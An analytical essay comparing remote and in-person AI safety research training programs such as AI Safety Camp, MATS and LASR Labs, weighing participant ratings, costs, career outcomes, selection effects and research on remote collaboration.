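Nobody seems to have randomly assigned AI safety newcomers to a remote team or a shared office. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from AI Safety Camp, which ran three residential editions before moving online and used similar feedback forms for most editions.

| Edition | Format | Forms returned | Would recommend the camp (out of 10) | Overall rating (out of 5) |
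|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | Residential, ten days | 20 | N/A | 4.75 |
| AISC2 | Residential, ten days | 21 | 9.4 | 4.76 |
| AISC3 | Residential, ten days | 25 | 9.2 | 4.46 |
| AISC4 | Online, ten days | 19 | 8.4 | 3.83 |
| AISC5 | Online, 18 weeks | 19 | 8.2 | 4.16 |
| AISC6 | Online, 20 weeks | 19 | 8.7 | 4.16 |
| AISC8 | Online, 15 weeks | 34 | 7.6 | 3.88 |
| AISC9 | Online, 15 weeks | 44 | 8.3 | 4.05 |

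These scores come from AI Safety Camp. Participants in AISC2 and AISC3 rated their likelihood of recommending the camp out of 5, so their scores are doubled in the table. AISC7, the last edition held in person, had no feedback form. The length of AISC8 is based on the March start given in its call for applicants, although the statistics list a January start.

AISC3, held in Madrid, and AISC4, held on video calls a year later, are the best pair to compare because both had a ten-day main event and about the same number of participants. The overall rating fell from 4.46 to 3.83. Ratings of the earlier stages hardly changed, going from 4.35 to 4.22 for the application process and from 3.85 to 3.83 for the preparation phase. AISC4 participants therefore probably did like the main event less, rather than just rating everything more harshly.

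But a lot more than the venue changed. The organisers reworded the overall question, from how people felt about the camp to how satisfied they were with it. Ellen was the only organiser who worked on both editions, and the AISC4 team had to switch to video at short notice. The samples are also very small. AI Safety Camp doesn't publish the spread of the scores, but if the standard deviation was 0.8, the margin of error on the difference would be about half a point, which is most of the fall in the score.

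The rating recovered to 4.16 at AISC5, where the organisers designed the schedule for people at home, which suggests that the rushed switch was part of the problem. Still, every online edition has scored lower than every residential one. The real gap may be larger, because 66 of the 75 people at the residential camps returned a form, compared with 19 of 45 at AISC6. On the other hand, the residential ratings may partly reflect how enjoyable it is to spend ten days with like-minded people on Gran Canaria, rather than how much participants learned.

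The forms are no help on whether people get more done in person, because the organisers first asked about productivity at AISC4.

The people interviewed for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* tended to think they would prefer the remote version, although the interviewer had expected them to care about meeting in person. This preference is weak because they hadn't tried both. About 39 people have attended the camp more than once, and some of them must know both formats. The organisers could learn more by asking them than by sending out another round of forms.

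### What a shared office changes

People in a shared office can get feedback from teammates much faster than people on remote teams. After a week choosing projects, a team at LASR Labs has twelve weeks, or about 60 working days, to write a paper. A member who doubts a result can ask the person at the next desk and try something else that afternoon. By comparison, a team at AISC11 had about 14 weekly calls.

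Working in person does less to speed up expert feedback. Most of LASR's supervisors have jobs elsewhere, at places such as Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS ran its summer 2026 program in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on what each mentor preferred, so a fellow in one city may talk to a mentor in another by video. MATS also gives every fellow a research manager, who can notice that someone is stuck before the mentor does. A remote program could hire research managers too, as Kairos plans to for SPAR.

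AI Safety Camp held its fourth, fifth and sixth editions online. Satisfaction with mentors and feedback was 3.72 out of 5 at AISC4 and 3.58 at AISC5, then rose to 4.11 at AISC6, when established mentors picked the topics. This suggests that better access to mentors can improve feedback in a remote program.

Informal contact is harder to reproduce remotely. LASR's teams work in a London office with staff from Apollo Research and several other AI safety organisations, so participants can meet potential employers at lunch. In a MATS alumni survey, 63% of scholars said they had met a research collaborator through the program. At the first camp in Gran Canaria, participants rated the other people there 4.6 out of 5 and their own teams 4.3.

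Participants in online programs mostly get to know their own team. AI Safety Camp asks participants how likely they are to contact someone on another team for help, and the average fell from 3.28 at AISC4 to 3.00, 2.74 and then 2.50 at AISC8 and AISC9. Over the same period, the score for contacting a teammate stayed at 4 or above. The later editions were much larger, and their members were no longer on video together all day. Both changes probably contributed to the decline.

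Putting people in one building doesn't always make the socialising better. Participants were about as happy with it in Madrid (3.31 out of 5) as on video at AISC4 (3.39). Living together also has risks that an online program mostly avoids. Ellen gave the example of a final party with alcohol where the organisers fail to check on people and someone crosses another person's boundaries.

Full-time work has a clearer benefit for focus, because people who work on one project all week don't have to recall each weekend where they left off. But full-time researchers can still choose shallow questions. One MATS mentor at a recent poster session thought that a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, since a scholar's career benefits most from a project that other people can easily judge. Participants in part-time programs have the same incentive and less time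 to work on deeper questions.

### Five programs compared

The table uses the most recent figures available for each program and assumes a 40-hour week for the full-time ones.

| Program | Hours per person | Places | Cost per participant | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 140 | About 187 at AISC10, including leads | About $1,000 at AISC10 | 43 known jobs by early 2025 |
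| SPAR, spring 2026 | 65–260 | More than 400 | Unclear | About 80 people in full-time roles, from all Kairos programs |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 480 | About 120 | $35,000 for an extra place in 2025 | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 520 | Unclear | At least £15,000 | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 400 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

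ERA, the ten-week Cambridge fellowship, runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027 and pays its fellows. LASR pays a £15,000 stipend and also covers food, flights and an office.

LASR's publication record is far better than the camp's. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort, and that LASR had three papers at the main conference that year. If these are the same papers, the cohort wrote about six, so one different decision would have changed the acceptance rate by 17 percentage points. Even so, three main-conference papers from about 20 people is an excellent result. At AISC10, four of the 27 projects on the output list produced a paper of any kind.

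### Stronger applicants and more hours

The programs start with different people, so the difference between 12 jobs per hundred people and 80 or 90 can't all be attributed to a shared office. MATS made 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, or about 5%, according to its unsigned analysis of the selection process (MATS, 2026). At AISC10, project leads offered places to more than 40% of applicants. LASR looks for people with machine learning experience and strong quantitative skills who want to join a technical safety team within a year. Many of them would find such a job without LASR. If 60% of MATS's scholars would have entered the field anyway, for example, the program's effect is 20 percentage points.

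The hours differ almost as much, with a LASR participant working 520, nearly four times as many as a camp member. Nobody knows how camp members would do with 520 hours, because no remote program in the table offers that many.

The ways of counting also favour the in-person programs. MATS bases its 80% on alumni who graduated before 2025, which is reasonable because people need time to find work, but Ellen counted only the jobs he knew about. MATS also includes alumni at OpenAI, whose jobs Ellen and his colleagues consider harmful. Only 123 of the roughly 450 people MATS had trained answered its more detailed 2025 alumni survey, and MATS warns in its analysis that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

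In that survey, the benefits of MATS that respondents credited most often were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Only the connections clearly depend on spending time together. A well-known mentor, for example, can write a reference for someone they have met only on video.

Selection at MATS is also less precise than its low offer rate suggests. According to the analysis, applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, though its figures for three cohorts range from 8% to 34%. A coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. These results suggest that MATS can't reliably rank people near the cut-off, and that some of those it narrowly rejects are as capable as those it accepts. They don't mean that the average rejected applicant is just as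 good, because they concern people MATS had already admitted. A remote program can give capable people who were narrowly rejected somewhere to work in the meantime.

Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, has said he would bet that the average SPAR participant has significantly less research impact than the average MATS participant. He is probably right, but he also noted that many other factors could explain the difference, and he suggested tracking the alumni of several programs over time. Such a study would still mainly compare the people the programs choose, unless evaluators could match participants by their ability and experience before the program.

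### Is the camp fifty times cheaper?

AI Safety Camp was short of money in early 2024. Marius Hobbhahn, who had attended both the camp and MATS, wrote at the time that the camp had less impact but was probably about 50 times cheaper, which he thought made it clearly worth continuing. He said he had done no research for the estimate.

Kidd told donors that each additional MATS scholar in summer 2025 would cost $35,000, which may leave out some salaries and other costs that MATS pays anyway. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists an Open Philanthropy grant of $23.6 million over two years. If the grant covered four or five cohorts of 120, that would be $39,000 to $49,000 per scholar. The wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check, and MATS has other donors, so this confirms only that $35,000 is about the right size.

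How AI Safety Camp compares with in-person cohorts depends on the edition and on whether that edition pays stipends. The table counts leads as participants. It assumes teams of four for the AISC11 and AISC12 budgets, and 27 projects for AISC12.

| Version of the camp | Cost per person | Cost of a MATS place as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AISC11, smallest full budget | $610 | 57 |
| AISC10, final spending | $1,010 | 35 |
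| AISC12, basic budget | $1,170 | 30 |
| AISC11, with stipends for everyone | $2,010 | 17 |

Hobbhahn's ratio holds for a camp that pays its organisers very little and its participants nothing. A ratio of about 30 better reflects the cost of a normal edition. The ratio will probably rise again, because MATS is becoming more expensive. For autumn 2026, MATS offered each participant a stipend of $1,250 a week and a computing budget of $2,000 a week, which comes to up to $39,000 over twelve weeks, before housing, meals and travel.

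AISC10 cost about $7 per hour of a participant's work, and MATS cost about $73. Much of the difference is because MATS pays for its fellows' rent and food, while camp members cover their own from a salary, savings or a student loan.

A low cost per participant is also useful only if the program produces results. One reader applied the 50-fold ratio to Arb's cost per new researcher, which would put MATS at $600,000 to $1.5 million per researcher. An organiser replied that Hobbhahn had probably meant the cost per participant. That must be right, because the larger figure would hold only if MATS were no better than the camp at producing researchers.

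At Arb's conversion rate, each new researcher from AISC10 cost roughly $12,000 to $24,000, less than one place at MATS. MATS therefore couldn't beat the camp on this measure even if every one of its scholars became a researcher because of the program. This is partly a flaw in the measure, which counts a beginner who publishes a first paper the same as someone ready to lead work at a major laboratory. A donor can reasonably fund both programs. But if $35,000 could pay for either one more MATS scholar or about 30 more people at the camp, and the camp had enough good project leads to take them, the camp would need only modest results to be the better choice.

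### Experiments and citation records

Research on other kinds of work gives some idea of which tasks people do worse remotely. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned 301 pairs of people to work in the same room or by video from separate rooms. Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for an everyday product, such as a frisbee, and one minute to choose the best idea.

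In an experiment by Brucks and Levav, pairs on video came up with about 15 ideas on average, compared with 17 for pairs in the same room, and about 15% fewer creative ones. They were no worse at choosing among their ideas. Pairs on video also had fewer ideas in the researchers' field experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries. Brucks and Levav argue that people on a call fix their eyes on the screen, and that this narrower visual focus also narrows their thinking.

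The effect is real but small, and a five-minute task with a frisbee is very different from three months of research. Members of a remote team can also think of ideas on their own and post them to the team's chat.

Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu analysed 20 million research articles from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020 in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), which Nature published in 2023. They used citations to distinguish work that disrupts a field, which later researchers cite instead of earlier work, from work that develops existing ideas. Remote teams were less likely than teams in one place to produce disruptive work and more likely to develop existing ideas. The researchers also tracked how people's roles changed when they switched between remote and in-person teams. Scientists were more likely to conceive ideas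 together when they worked in the same place, and tended to coordinate technical work on established ideas when they worked remotely.

The evidence is observational, so the kind of project may explain some of the pattern. A team might recruit distant partners because the idea is settled and the project needs a particular technical skill. Even a small average difference is easy to detect in a sample of millions. The study is weak evidence of how much a given team would gain by moving into one room. A newcomer's first project rarely produces a breakthrough, whether the team is remote or in person.

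Still, the two studies agree that distance does the most harm while people are working out what to do. AI Safety Camp has avoided part of this problem since AISC8, because leads now arrive with a written plan. The problem remains for conceptual projects, where the team keeps revising the question. Ellen has guessed that conceptual work may go better at a retreat, with spontaneous conversations and a flip chart, and that an online edition might suit machine learning projects better.

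These findings suggest holding a short meeting near the start, if the organisers had money for one. The founders instead planned months of online work followed by a retreat to finish the research. At the first camp's rate of €58 per person per day, a three-day meeting would cost €174 per person at 2018 prices, though flights for a team on three continents could cost far more.

### Who can only take part from home

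Many people who could do the research cannot take a full-time fellowship. LASR's £15,000 stipend equals three months' pay for an engineer earning £60,000 a year, so that engineer would lose little income. But they would still need thirteen weeks' leave from their employer, or would have to resign before knowing whether research suits them. At AI Safety Camp, they can find out in the evenings and at weekends. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* tells donors that participants can test their fit alongside a degree or a day job and from their own time zone.

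People can join a remote program without a visa. MATS and LASR, which run in person, both help with visas, but the timing can still be tight. LASR sends offers in November for a program that starts on 11 January, which leaves about two months to complete the paperwork and arrange to leave home.

Parents and carers may gain the most from working remotely, since an in-person program's stipend doesn't help much if nobody else can collect the children from school. But they still have to find ten unpaid hours a week, and a single parent may find it easier to pay for childcare during a funded full-time program than to do research after the children are asleep.

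AI Safety Camp tells donors that it attracts newcomers from fields such as law and hardware design and from places such as India. It gives examples but no counts, so it isn't clear how many participants could not have joined an in-person program. The camp could find out by asking applicants whether they could have taken a full-time place in London or Berkeley that year.

### Moving on to an in-person program

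Many people use a remote program as preparation for a full-time one. MATS advises applicants to gain experience by joining research programs like SPAR. Linsefors says some camp participants later get into MATS, and she takes this as proof that the camp helps people MATS doesn't yet recognise. But MATS might have accepted them without the camp once they had a little more experience.

No program appears to publish how many people make this move, so there are only individual cases, such as Hobbhahn's. Skylar, a research manager, spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and, according to MATS, changed careers in 2025 after taking BlueDot Impact courses and attending AI Safety Camp. People also move the other way. One respondent to a MATS alumni survey was working on an interpretability project at the camp.

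MATS could probably produce a count quickly, because its summer 2026 application form asked about earlier research programs. Its selection analysis found that merely listing such programs gave reviewers little information. Among references, those from people at AI safety organisations best predicted who got in, and a publication record was among the most consistent signals. The value of such references favours SPAR participants, whose mentors often work at these organisations. A camp member whose lead is a second-year doctoral student will depend more on having finished work to show.

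AISC11's projects ended on 19 April 2026, after LASR's 30 March deadline for its summer program, so camp members had to apply to LASR with unfinished work. MATS now runs three cohorts a year instead of two. It took applications for its first autumn cohort until 7 June, which gave camp members seven weeks after their projects ended to finish a write-up and ask for references.
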